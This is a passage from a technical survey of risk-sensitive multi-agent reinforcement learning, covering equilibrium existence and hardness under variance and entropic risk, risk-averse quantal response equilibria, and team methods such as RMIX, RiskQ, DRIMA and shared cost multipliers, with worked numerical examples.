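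The exception is $a = b$. If agent 2 then randomises evenly, agent 1 has the same 50% chance of winning $a$ whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid mixing. Crawford credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with showing that, in a zero-sum game, this requires each payoff to appear equally often in every row and column. Matching pennies meets this condition, so a variance penalty does not change its equilibrium, whereas the shared variance limit of 0.5 in the previous section removed it.

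Crawford's remedy is an equilibrium in the agents' beliefs. Each agent's belief about the other may assign probability to several actions, provided that each is a best response, but neither agent has to randomise. If agent 2 is risk-neutral, it believes that agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 1/3, and agent 1 believes that agent 2 does so with probability 0.457. Crawford proves that such beliefs exist in every finite game with continuous preferences. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (2020) proves that equilibria exist for a different kind of risk aversion, using a definition that treats probability distributions over a set of strategies as best responses. Equilibrium in beliefs has a practical weakness for learning agents, because if agent 1 always chooses the same action, agent 2 will learn this from experience and drop its belief.

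### Rare equilibria that are hard to detect

Crawford's game also shows why equilibria with randomising agents are rare under a variance penalty. Agent 1 will mix only if its two actions have equal means, since otherwise mixing adds variance, and they must then have equal variances too. A single value of $q$ satisfies both conditions only by coincidence. In this game, equal means require $q = 1/3$, but at that $q$ the variances are 0.89 and 0.22.

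In *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010) state that in almost all games, risk-averse players have no equilibrium in which anyone randomises, so any equilibrium must be in deterministic strategies, and there may be none. They also state that for several common risk measures, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete.

Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, report that Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged gaps and errors in their proof of the second statement that they thought they could repair but had not. Mavronicolas and Monien also show that mean plus variance of cost does not satisfy the strict concavity condition that the first statement relies on. Separate work by Brautbar and colleagues implies that randomised equilibria are rare for that measure.

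Mavronicolas and Monien prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-hard for agents that minimise mean cost plus a multiple of the cost's variance or standard deviation. The problem therefore stays hard even when all the costs are small numbers. The result holds for games with two agents. It also holds for games in which many agents have two actions each, when the variance or standard deviation has weight 1.

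The two-agent proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a game. Each agent can choose a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause, or one of two actions from a cost version of Crawford's game.

- If some assignment satisfies the formula, both agents can randomise evenly over its $m$ true literals. Each then pays exactly 1 every time, so there is no risk.
- An agent that switches to a variable pays $m$ with probability $1/m$ and otherwise nothing. Its mean cost is still 1, but it now bears risk.
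- An agent that switches to a clause pays $m$ whenever the other agent picks a literal in that clause. A satisfied clause contains at least one of the true literals, so the mean cost is at least 1.
- If no assignment satisfies the formula, any attempt to play this way leaves some clause without a true literal. Switching to that clause costs nothing, so the agents will not stay with their literals. The Crawford actions have no equilibrium either.

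An algorithm that could always decide whether the game has an equilibrium could therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result. A computer can easily check a two-agent game for deterministic equilibria by trying every pair of actions. The difficulty comes from rare cases designed to have a randomised equilibrium. Brautbar and colleagues proved that a correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared random signal, always exists for mean plus variance.

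### Entropic objectives always have an equilibrium

Entropic risk does not penalise an agent for mixing two actions that it values equally. Mavronicolas and Monien explain, for a broader class of measures, that one can replace every payoff $x$ with a transformed payoff, here $-e^{-\beta x}$, and look for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists, even if the agents have different risk weights.

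In the equilibrium of Crawford's game under entropic risk with $\beta = 1$ for both agents, agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.21 and agent 2 does so with probability 0.42. The mean-variance approximation of entropic risk at $\beta = 1$ is the same objective under which the game had no equilibrium. So a game can have an equilibrium under one risk measure but not under another that ranks most policies the same way.

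The argument extends to Markov games of fixed length without discounting. At the last step, the agents face a one-shot game with transformed payoffs. The multiplicative Bellman equation then gives the payoffs for the step before, which are again linear in each agent's own action probabilities. Repeating this back to the first step gives an equilibrium in policies that depend on the state and the time step. Finding it may take too long, because no efficient general method for computing Nash equilibria is known, even for risk-neutral agents.

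### Counting only the other agents' randomness

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) prove in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that risk-averse agents always have an equilibrium, and that it can be computed efficiently under a further assumption. This is compatible with the hardness results, despite the apparent contradiction, because risk refers to different sources of randomness in each.

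In the negative results, an agent is averse to all variation in its payoff, including variation caused by its own random choices. Mazumdar and colleagues instead average the agent's payoff over its own actions, then apply the risk measure only to variation caused by the other agents' actions. For example, suppose that in Crawford's game agent 2 chooses action 1 with probability 1/3, and agent 1's score is its mean payoff minus half the variance.

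| Policy of agent 1 | All randomness counts | Only agent 2's randomness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Always action 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Action 1 with probability 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

If agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 1/3, it averages 2/3 against either action of agent 2. In the last column, this mixing therefore removes all the risk and is strictly the best policy. The same holds for agent 2, so the game has an equilibrium in which both agents choose action 1 a third of the time.

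The general proof is similar. When the agent averages over its own actions first, its objective is concave in its own action probabilities for every convex risk measure, including those that are not positively homogeneous, such as entropic risk. Its set of best responses is therefore convex. Mazumdar and colleagues also allow a less cautious version, in which the agent applies the risk measure to each of its actions separately and then averages the results. That objective is linear in the agent's own action probabilities, so an equilibrium also exists.

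One defence of ignoring an agent's own randomness is that this is common practice in risk-sensitive control, where agents are averse only to what they cannot control. But hedging by randomizing protects an agent only on average, not in a single play. At the equilibrium of Crawford's game, agent 1 still receives nothing in 4 plays out of 9. A designer who cares about the loss in each run would have to count that variation, and the negative results would then apply.

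Risk aversion can also change how much the agents' interests conflict. Suppose agent 2 pays agent 1 one unit if their actions match and nothing otherwise, and agent 2 chooses action 1 with probability 0.3. The entropic risk weights are 10 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1 raises its probability of action 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, its risk-adjusted value rises from 0.32 to 0.49, while agent 2's risk-adjusted cost falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Both agents gain, even though the game is zero-sum in money. This matters for computation because many efficient methods rely on zero-sum structure.

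### The imagined adversary and the four-player game

To make the equilibrium computable, Mazumdar and colleagues add bounded rationality. Each agent gives better actions higher probability but never plays any action with probability zero. The result is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, or RQE. With two agents, agent $i$ maximises

$$G^i = \min_{p^i} \Big\{ (\pi^i)^\top R^i p^i + \frac{1}{\tau_i} D(p^i, \pi^{-i}) \Big\} - \epsilon_i\, \nu(\pi^i) ,$$

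where $R^i$ is here the matrix of agent $i$'s payoffs. The minimum describes an imagined adversary that replaces the other agent's policy $\pi^{-i}$ with a worse one, $p^i$. The function $D$ measures how far $p^i$ is from $\pi^{-i}$, and the risk weight $\tau_i$ sets how cheaply the adversary can move away. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, this is entropic risk. The last term penalises policies that are close to deterministic. One choice is the log barrier, $\nu(\pi) = -\sum_a \log \pi(a)$, and $\epsilon_i$ sets its strength.

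*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, a 2026 paper by Yizhou Zhang and Eric Mazumdar, treats the two adversaries as players, which turns the two-agent game into a four-player game. In any Nash equilibrium of the four-player game, the two agents' strategies form an RQE of the original game.

Adding players helps because each agent and its adversary have exactly opposite objectives. Let $z$ list all four policies, and let $F(z)$ list the gradients of the four players' costs. The game is monotone if, for some positive weights $w_k$ and any two joint policies $z$ and $z'$,

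$$\sum_k w_k\, (z_k - z'_k)^\top \big(F_k(z) - F_k(z')\big) \ge 0 .$$

Monotonicity is the counterpart of convexity for games. In a strongly monotone game, the left side of the monotonicity inequality is at least a fixed positive multiple of $\|z - z'\|^2$. Gradient steps of a suitable size then bring any two joint policies closer together, so repeated steps converge to a single equilibrium.

If an agent and its adversary have the same weight, the payoff matrix contributes equal and opposite amounts to the sum and cancels out. What remains depends only on $D$, $\nu$, $\tau$ and $\epsilon$, so the condition for monotonicity is the same for every two-agent game. With KL divergence and the log barrier, it comes to

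$$4\epsilon_1 \tau_2 > \frac{w_2}{w_1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4\epsilon_2 \tau_1 > \frac{w_1}{w_2} .$$

Suitable weights exist if $16\,\epsilon_1 \epsilon_2 \tau_1 \tau_2 > 1$. Two identical agents need a risk weight $\tau$ above 1.25 when $\epsilon = 0.2$ and above 25 when $\epsilon = 0.01$.

Nearly rational agents must therefore be very risk-averse. A larger $\tau$ lets the adversary deviate further from the other agent's real policy, so the agent's choice depends less on that policy. In the limit of large $\tau$, each agent prepares for the worst and ignores the other's policy. A very large $\epsilon$ instead fixes each policy regardless of payoffs. The equilibrium becomes unique and computable because the agents respond less sharply to each other, but it can lie far from the Nash equilibria of the original game.

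Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the computable range is realistic because they found parameters within it that reproduce people's average choices in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. This is a weak test because each game is a variant of matching pennies with two choice frequencies to match, and the model has four adjustable parameters.

### From one-shot games to Markov games

In a Markov game, the value of an action depends on the equilibrium that the agents will play in the next state. Zhang and Mazumdar write this as a Bellman equation,

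$$Q^i(s,a) = r^i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathrm{RQE}_i\big(Q(s', \cdot)\big) ,$$

where $\mathrm{RQE}_i$ is agent $i$'s value at the equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $Q(s', \cdot)$. In this version, the agents are averse only to each other's randomness and take the plain average over the next state.

This equation is awkward with Nash equilibria in place of RQE, because a one-shot game may have several Nash equilibria and a tiny change in payoffs can abruptly change which one is chosen. Under strong monotonicity, changing every payoff by at most $\delta$ moves the RQE by at most a constant times $\delta$. If $\gamma$ is also below some threshold and $D$ meets further conditions, the equation defines a contraction and so has one solution, which gives policies that depend only on the current state.

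Solving for the equilibrium exactly at every step would be slow, so the learning algorithm takes one step towards it at a time:

1. In every state, each agent moves its policy a small step towards higher value against its adversary, and each adversary moves a small step towards lower value.
2. The agents act in the environment for a number of time steps.
3. Each agent's critic moves its estimates of $Q$ a much smaller step towards the observed rewards plus the estimated value of the next state.

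The actor is faster than the critic, the reverse of the primal-dual method. The proof uses the contraction of $Q$ rather than the improvement of each policy, so the policies must stay close to the equilibrium for the current $Q$. With constant step sizes, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks geometrically, down to a floor proportional to the critic's step size. The adversary's update uses the other agent's actual policy, so the agents cannot learn independently. Zhang and Mazumdar leave independent learning for future work.

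The theorem covers the case where values are stored in a table. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends RQE to large state spaces in which $Q$ is a weighted sum of known features. Its bound on the total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{K}$, plus a term proportional to $K$ for errors in computing the equilibrium and the risk measures. The paper treats aversion to risk from other agents separately from aversion to risk from the environment, because agents change their policies during learning while the environment's probabilities stay fixed.

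### Experiments with the risk-averse equilibrium

Zhang and Mazumdar begin with an inspection game. The inspectee can defect or comply, and the inspector can audit or not. The table gives the inspectee's payoff first. (The paper's verbal description of the payoffs differs from its matrices, which are the source of these numbers.)

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0, −3 | 5, −5 |
| Comply | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

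In the only Nash equilibrium, the inspectee defects 60% of the time and the inspector audits 40% of the time. Risk-neutral gradient descent without a regulariser failed to converge. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ for both agents, as the risk weight increased, gradient descent converged faster, the inspectee complied more, and the inspector audited less.

Complying guarantees the inspectee a payoff of 3, so a risk-averse inspectee complies more often, which makes auditing less worthwhile. Without the regulariser, even a small risk weight of 0.1 for both agents lowers the equilibrium rates to about 45% for defection and 35% for audits.

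In the second experiment, two agents share a five-by-five grid with a cooperation zone and a defection zone for each agent. At each step, both earn 2 if both are in the cooperation zone. If one cooperates while the other is in its own defection zone, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0.5. If both defect, neither earns anything. A risk-neutral agent prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, so two risk-neutral agents have two equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector.

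Zhang and Mazumdar trained agents for 20,000 episodes of 50 steps, ten times with risk aversion and ten times without. The risk-averse agents learned faster and more consistently, and some of the risk-neutral runs may never have converged. Two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, were run five times each and were also less stable than the risk-averse agents.

In a one-step version with the same payoffs, the experiment's risk weight of 5 and no regulariser, risk aversion produces an equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability of about 0.999, because each agent's objective gives extra weight to the chance that the other will defect. The two unequal equilibria also remain. An adversary limited by KL divergence cannot give any weight to an action that the other agent never takes, so an agent whose partner always cooperates sees no risk in defecting. Bounded rationality removes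 these two equilibria by keeping every action's probability above zero.

Risk aversion promotes cooperation here because cooperating is the better reply to a defector. It would favour defection in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better reply. Risk aversion can also prevent agents from finishing a task. In a cliff-walking test by Mazumdar and colleagues, agents slipped more often when they were close together, and a more risk-averse agent kept out of the other's way but did not reach its goal.

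The third experiment is Simple Tag, in which two slow pursuers try to catch a faster agent. Zhang and Mazumdar first trained all three agents together and then fixed the fast agent's policy, so that the pursuers formed a team with a common reward. The table gives the mean final reward and its standard deviation over five training runs.

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
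| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

The risk-averse method's lead of 1.24 over MAPPO is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so the five runs do not show that it achieves a higher reward, though they suggest that its training is more consistent. But this standard deviation measures variation between training runs, whereas risk usually means variation in reward between episodes.

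Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that the experiments also go beyond the theory. The gridworld agents have $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\tau = 5$, which would satisfy the monotonicity condition with a log barrier. But the experiment used an entropy bonus with KL divergence for numerical stability, and monotonicity can fail for that pair when an action's probability is close to zero. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99, which is unlikely to meet the theorem's requirement that $\gamma$ be small enough.

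### Equilibrium bias when agents differ in risk aversion

Even when an equilibrium exists, learning agents reach it only approximately, and someone has to decide how to measure the remaining error. A common measure is regret. In each episode $k$, it takes the largest amount that any agent $i$ could gain by changing its policy alone, and it adds these amounts up:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_i \Big\{ \max_{\pi^i} G^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_k) - G^i(\pi_k) \Big\} .$$

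*Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fei and Xu, 2024) shows that this measure can be misleading when agents have entropic objectives with different risk weights, because it favours the most risk-sensitive agents and can fail to account for the others. Fei and Xu call this effect equilibrium bias.

The cause is that errors grow exponentially with the risk weight. Suppose returns lie between 0 and $H$. An agent with weight $\beta$ estimates $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$ from samples that lie between $e^{-\beta H}$ and 1, so its sampling error is at worst proportional to $1 - e^{-\beta H}$. To recover the entropic value, it takes a logarithm and divides by $\beta$, which can magnify a small error by up to $e^{\beta H}/\beta$. The two factors together give

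$$c(\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta H} - 1}{\beta} .$$

With $H = 10$, this is about 17 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 1$.

Suppose that there are two agents, one with each of these weights, and that an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $22{,}000\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants that the agents share. This guarantee is reasonable for the agent with $\beta = 1$ but almost meaningless for the other, less risk-sensitive agent, which could fall short by 10, the maximum, in each of the first 4.8 million episodes without violating the bound. An algorithm designed to reduce this regret can also neglect that agent while the other has more to gain.

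Fei and Xu propose risk-balanced regret, which accounts for each agent's risk sensitivity so that the most sensitive agent no longer dominates. The effect is easiest to see by dividing each agent's potential gain by its own $c(\beta)$ before taking the maximum. A bound of $\sqrt{K}$ on the balanced sum then limits the first agent's total shortfall to about $17\sqrt{K}$, which a shortfall of 10 per episode would exceed by the third episode. The more sensitive agent's limit remains $22{,}000\sqrt{K}$.

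Fei and Xu's learning algorithm keeps a separate optimistic value estimate for each agent, in exponential form and with that agent's own risk weight. They prove that each estimate is at least as high as the value the agent would get from its best change of policy. At an exact equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy, so neither kind of regret grows. While the policies are still approximate, the choice between the two kinds affects how the error is divided among the agents.

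## Sharing a risk objective or a risk limit within a team

In a team, all agents receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. They usually train together, with a central learner that has access to all the information, and then act separately, each on its own observations. The central learner has to turn one team objective into rules that the agents can follow without consulting each other. Good methods for this exist when the objective is expected return. Risk is harder to divide, because a team's risk depends on whether its members' bad outcomes coincide, and no agent can tell this from its own outcomes.

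### Why expected values divide and CVaR does not

Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, too many to compare at every step. Value factorisation avoids the search. The team learns a value $Q_i$ for each agent, which depends only on that agent's observations and action, and combines these into an estimate of the team's value $Q$. The simplest combination is a sum. QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination that rises when one agent's value rises. In both cases the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action:

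$$\arg\max_{a} Q(a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(a_n)\Big) .$$

This is the individual-global-max condition. Adding the agents' expected values gives the team's exact expected value if the team's reward is the sum of one part per agent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts are correlated.

CVaR has no such rule. Suppose two agents each choose between a safe job, which gives the team a reward of 2, and a project, which gives the team a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The projects succeed or fail independently, and $\alpha = 0.1$.

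| Choices | Expected team return | Sum of the agents' CVaRs | CVaR of the team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One safe, one project | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Both projects | 18 | 0 | 9 |

With two projects, the worst 10% of outcomes consist of a 1% chance that both fail and a 9% chance that exactly one does, so the team's CVaR is $(0.01 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 10)/0.1 = 9$. An agent that considers only the CVaR of its own job takes the safe one. An agent that maximises the team's CVaR also takes the safe job if its partner does, because switching alone lowers the team's CVaR from 4 to 2, and the agents reach 9 only if they switch together.

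If the two projects always failed together, the team's CVaR would be 0, the same as the sum of the agents' individual CVaRs. The team's CVaR equals this sum exactly when the agents' good and bad outcomes coincide in this way. Otherwise, because CVaR is superadditive, the sum can understate the team's CVaR but cannot overstate it.

### RMIX: a CVaR for every agent

The method from *RMIX* (2021) replaces each agent's expected value with a CVaR. Each agent has a distributional critic, computes the CVaR of the return for each of its actions, and takes the action with the highest. During training, a network of the QMIX type combines the agents' CVaRs into one team value,

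$$Q = f\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_1}(Z_1),\, \dots,\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_n}(Z_n)\big),$$

where $Z_i$ is agent $i$'s return distribution. The team receives a single reward, so agent $i$ has no return of its own from which to learn $Z_i$. As Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *RiskQ*, RMIX uses the CVaR values as substitute rewards for the individual agents.

A separate risk-level predictor chooses $\alpha_i$ during an episode. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023), it assesses risk from the similarity of the agents' trajectories. The choice of level can change behaviour abruptly. In the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a gamble on 10 or −10, the gamble's CVaR is $10 - 4/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.2, so an agent gambles at $\alpha = 0.9$ and plays safe at $\alpha = 0.7$.

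A changing risk level makes it hard to say what the team as a whole is optimising. The combined value $Q$ is also not the CVaR of the team's return. Shen and colleagues point out that RMIX searches for the joint action with the highest $Q$, which is guaranteed to be the best action under the team's risk measure only at $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is the mean.

### RiskQ: making separate choices agree

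Shen and colleagues state the missing requirement as a condition on the whole team. For a risk measure $\rho$ and a team return $Z$,

$$\arg\max_{a} \rho[Z(a)] = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} \rho[Z_1(a_1)],\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} \rho[Z_n(a_n)]\Big) .$$

Under the risk-sensitive individual-global-max (RIGM) principle, if every agent takes the action with the best risk value in its own distribution, the resulting joint action has the best risk value for the team.

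Adding the agents' random returns does not meet the condition. In a counterexample from the paper, action $a$ returns 0.25 or 1 and action $b$ returns 0 or 100, each with probability one half. Risk is measured by value at risk at level 0.5, which is the lower outcome for each action. Each agent therefore prefers $a$, with a value at risk of 0.25, to $b$, with a value at risk of 0. If the outcomes are independent, the team's value at risk is 1.25 when both agents choose $a$, 1 when they choose different actions, and 100 when both choose $b$.

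RiskQ meets the condition by adding quantiles instead of returns. If $F_i^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile of $Z_i$ at level $u$, the network sets the team's quantile at the same level to

$$F^{-1}(u) = \sum_i k_i F_i^{-1}(u), \qquad k_i \ge 0 .$$

Value at risk is a single quantile, and CVaR is an average of the lowest ones. For any measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, with weights $w(u)$,

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 w(u) \sum_i k_i F_i^{-1}(u)\, du = \sum_i k_i\, \rho(Z_i) ,$$

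so each agent raises the team's value by raising its own. The argument requires weights $k_i$ that stay the same when the agents' actions change. An attention network computes them, and training adjusts the team's quantiles towards the observed reward plus the discounted distribution for the next step.

Adding quantiles at equal levels treats the agents' luck as perfectly aligned, the one case where CVaR is additive. Applied to the true distributions of the two projects, this method would give the team a CVaR of 0 instead of 9. RiskQ can partly correct this error because it fits the agents' distributions to the team's return, but the team's CVaR is still a sum of one term per agent. No such sum can reproduce the table above, since $4 + 9$ differs from $2 + 2$. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tried three more flexible networks, which performed worse in two StarCraft battles.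 The restriction may therefore matter less there than ease of training.

The main experiments used the Wang measure with parameter 0.75, which gives bad outcomes more weight. Under this measure, the earlier gamble's 20% chance of loss counts as about 46%, and the gamble is worth 0.73. Shen and colleagues ran each experiment with at least five random seeds.

- **Cliff navigation.** Two agents cross a grid of 4 by 11 or 4 by 15 cells. Each step costs 1, and a fall costs 100 and ends the episode. RiskQ reached the optimal return on both grids and beat RMIX and DRIMA, a method from 2022.
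- **Car following.** Two cars travel to a goal within sight of each other and may crash if they exceed a speed threshold. RiskQ had the best return and was the quickest to reach zero crashes.
- **StarCraft with unreliable teammates.** Three ranged units fight five melee units. In one version a teammate acts at random half the time during testing, and in two others the agents explore heavily during training. RiskQ had the highest win rate in all three.
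- **Standard StarCraft.** RiskQ did best in a hard battle between mixed forces, where RMIX came second. With two units against 64 weak ones, RMIX did poorly and DRIMA caught up with RiskQ only late in training. With 27 marines against 30, RiskQ came second.

RiskQ had the strongest results of the three methods in 2023, but apart from the crash count, these results are average returns or win rates, which do not measure a team's worst episodes.

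Shen and colleagues also made about half of the agents follow a different risk measure, and performance fell sharply. They read this as evidence for the RIGM condition. The result shows that teammates should use the same measure, but a team could share a measure and still break the condition, and the experiment did not test that case.

RiskQ also shares a problem with single-agent learning, which is that an agent that always takes the action with the best tail estimate can miss the best overall plan. Shen and colleagues added Lim and Malik's correction to RiskQ, but the combination performed poorly.

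### DRIMA: dice and teammates

Suppose a task pays 10 if a partner helps and −10 if not, and the partner currently helps 80% of the time. The return distribution is the same as the gamble's, so a method with one risk setting gives both the same value. But the partner can learn to help every time, while the gamble's odds are fixed.

DRIMA, which Kyunghwan Son and colleagues published in 2022, has separate risk levels for random transitions (environment risk) and the unpredictable actions of teammates (agent risk). *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts it with DFAC, which was the first method to combine distributional critics with value factorisation and has only one risk level. If the designer chose the worst half of outcomes for the environment and the best half for teammates, the gamble would be worth 2 and the joint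 task 10. If the agents were instead risk-neutral about the environment and still optimistic about teammates, the values would be 6 and 10.

The method gives each agent a utility network that takes the agent risk level as an input. A larger network receives the state, the environment risk level and the outputs of the utility networks, and approximates the team's true return distribution. A third network passes the agents' quantiles through a QMIX-type combination to approximate the same distribution in a form that separate agents can act on.

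That last step can break the RIGM condition. In a counterexample by Shen and colleagues, action $a$ is always worth 3, and action $b$ is worth 5 or 0 with equal probability. Each agent prefers $a$, which has the higher mean. If the combination adds the cubes of the agents' quantiles, the team's mean is $27 + 27 = 54$ when both choose $a$ and $62.5 + 62.5 = 125$ when both choose $b$. The combination rises with each agent's quantiles, as QMIX requires, but its curvature gives $b$ the higher mean.

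### Optimism about teammates as risk-seeking

In September 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mathematical account of optimism. Earlier optimistic methods relied on rules of thumb, such as hysteretic Q-learning, which lowers its estimates after bad outcomes more slowly than it raises them after good ones. The new account reverses the imagined adversary of risk-averse equilibria. An imagined helper replaces the team's policy $\pi$ with a better one, $\hat\pi$, and pays a penalty for the change:

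$$V(s) = \max_{\hat\pi} \Big\{ \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi) \Big\} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)} .$$

The right-hand side is entropic risk with the sign of the risk weight reversed, so high values get more weight in the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $V$ approaches the ordinary expected value.

Optimism helps because a teammate's mistakes early in training are weak evidence of what it will do later. Suppose two robots can each lift, stack or sweep. The team earns 10 if both lift, loses 10 if only one does, and earns 5 if neither does. At first, each robot chooses among the three at random.

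| Attitude to the partner's choice | Value of lifting | Value of stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, $\beta = 0.2$ | −8.02 | −4.98 |
| Risk-neutral | −3.33 | 0 |
| Optimistic, $\beta = 0.2$ | 4.69 | 3.10 |

A risk-neutral robot learns to avoid lifting, which makes lifting even less attractive to its partner. The robots end up earning 5, although they could earn 10. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An optimistic robot prefers lifting once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.12, so both start to lift more often and the mismatches disappear.

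(Risk aversion works against lifting because, unlike cooperating in the previous section's grid, lifting is the worst reply to a partner who does not join in.)

The distortion also shrinks as the robots' policy becomes closer to deterministic. The helper cannot choose an action that $\pi$ never takes, so for a deterministic policy the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is a stationary point of their objective if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the team finds the best equilibrium, because two robots that always stack are also in equilibrium.

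To learn these values separately, each agent keeps an estimate $Z(s) = e^{\beta V(s)}$ for every state. After a step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards $e^{\beta r} Z(s')^\gamma$, up to a constant factor. Averaging over many steps accounts for the teammates' actions, so the agent doesn't need to observe them. The derivation assumes deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, the same update also averages exponentials over their outcomes, which makes the agents optimistic about chance too.

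Optimism is justified only when low returns come from behaviour that the team can still improve, which excludes faulty equipment. Suppose a motor fault stops one robot from lifting in half of all attempts. Lifting then earns 0 on average, less than the 5 from other work. If the learner treats the fault as the partner's choice, lifting scores 6.62 at $\beta = 0.2$, so the robots keep trying to lift.

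Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on a small grid with exact calculations. The best joint position carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed, and a worse position carried a smaller penalty. The risk-neutral team spent most of its time in the worse position, and the optimistic team in the best one. In the second test, two agents learned from samples to keep a ball centred on a table they tilted together. The results table gives the final return over ten seeds.

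| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, $\beta = 0.04$ | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, $\beta = 0.01$ | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, $\beta = 0.003$ | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Separate Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The results rank in the order the theory would suggest, but the gap between the highest and lowest is just over 1% of the return, or about 1.5 standard errors. The grid gives clearer evidence because it contains the trap that optimism is meant to avoid.

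### Dividing a limit with one multiplier

Under implicit risk, the team maximises expected return subject to a shared limit. If the limit is on an expected total cost, the agents can divide it by applying the same penalty per unit of expected cost. Suppose two robots each choose between a safe and a risky way of working. Each robot that works the risky way adds 0.2 to the team's expected number of accidents, which must not exceed 0.2. The risky way adds 1 to the team's reward if robot 1 uses it and 2 if robot 2 does.

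With a common multiplier of 7, each robot's penalty for taking the risky way is $7 \times 0.2 = 1.4$. Robot 2 takes it and robot 1 does not, so the team gains 2 and uses exactly its limit. If the designer had instead given each robot half the limit, each could have taken the risky way half the time, for a team gain of only 1.5.

Each robot needs only the multiplier and its own effect on the total cost. A central coordinator still has to add up the costs and send out the multiplier, and an agent's effect on the total is harder to determine when costs come from interactions such as collisions. The duality gap also remains if agents randomise independently rather than using a shared random signal.

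This division does not work for variance. If two agents' contributions each have a variance of 64, the variance of their sum is 128 when they are independent, 256 when they rise and fall together, and 0 when they cancel out. A penalty on each agent's own variance is the same in all three cases. The next two methods limit expected costs.

### Local multipliers with exchange between neighbours

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, remove the central controller. Their agents maximise the average of their returns, and each has its own limit and multiplier. In the notation used here,

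$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \Big( J^i - \lambda^i \big( G^i - \kappa^i \big) \Big) .$$

An agent's actions can affect its neighbours' costs, so it needs to know their multipliers as well as its own. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of every agent's multiplier and policy parameters. A round of learning has three steps:

1. Each agent averages its estimates with those of its current neighbours on a communication network. The network may change from round to round and may have one-way links, for which the averaging rule corrects.
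2. Each agent measures its own cost and adjusts its own multiplier.
3. Each agent improves its policy, using its estimates of the multipliers and the rewards of agents within a set number of links.

The estimates converge to the true values, with an error of order $1/m$ for multipliers and $1/\sqrt{m}$ for policies after $m$ rounds. Agents share directly only with their neighbours, but by the same theorem every agent eventually holds accurate copies of everyone's multipliers and policies. Dai and colleagues present the exchange as a way to avoid exposing sensitive information, but leave formal privacy protection to future work.

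The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to bring the policy close to a stationary point of the Lagrangian, up to an error from ignoring distant agents. Dai and colleagues state that this convergence does not guarantee that the policy meets the limits.

They tested the method with 25 transmitters on a five-by-five grid. Neighboring transmitters, including diagonal ones, share access points, and a packet gets through only if no other transmitter uses the same access point at the same time. Each transmitter had a budget that allowed it to send about 36% of the time. Over 16 seeds, the method earned a clearly higher return than MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier primal-dual method with independent policies. All three methods started over budget, and the new method was the first to get under it.

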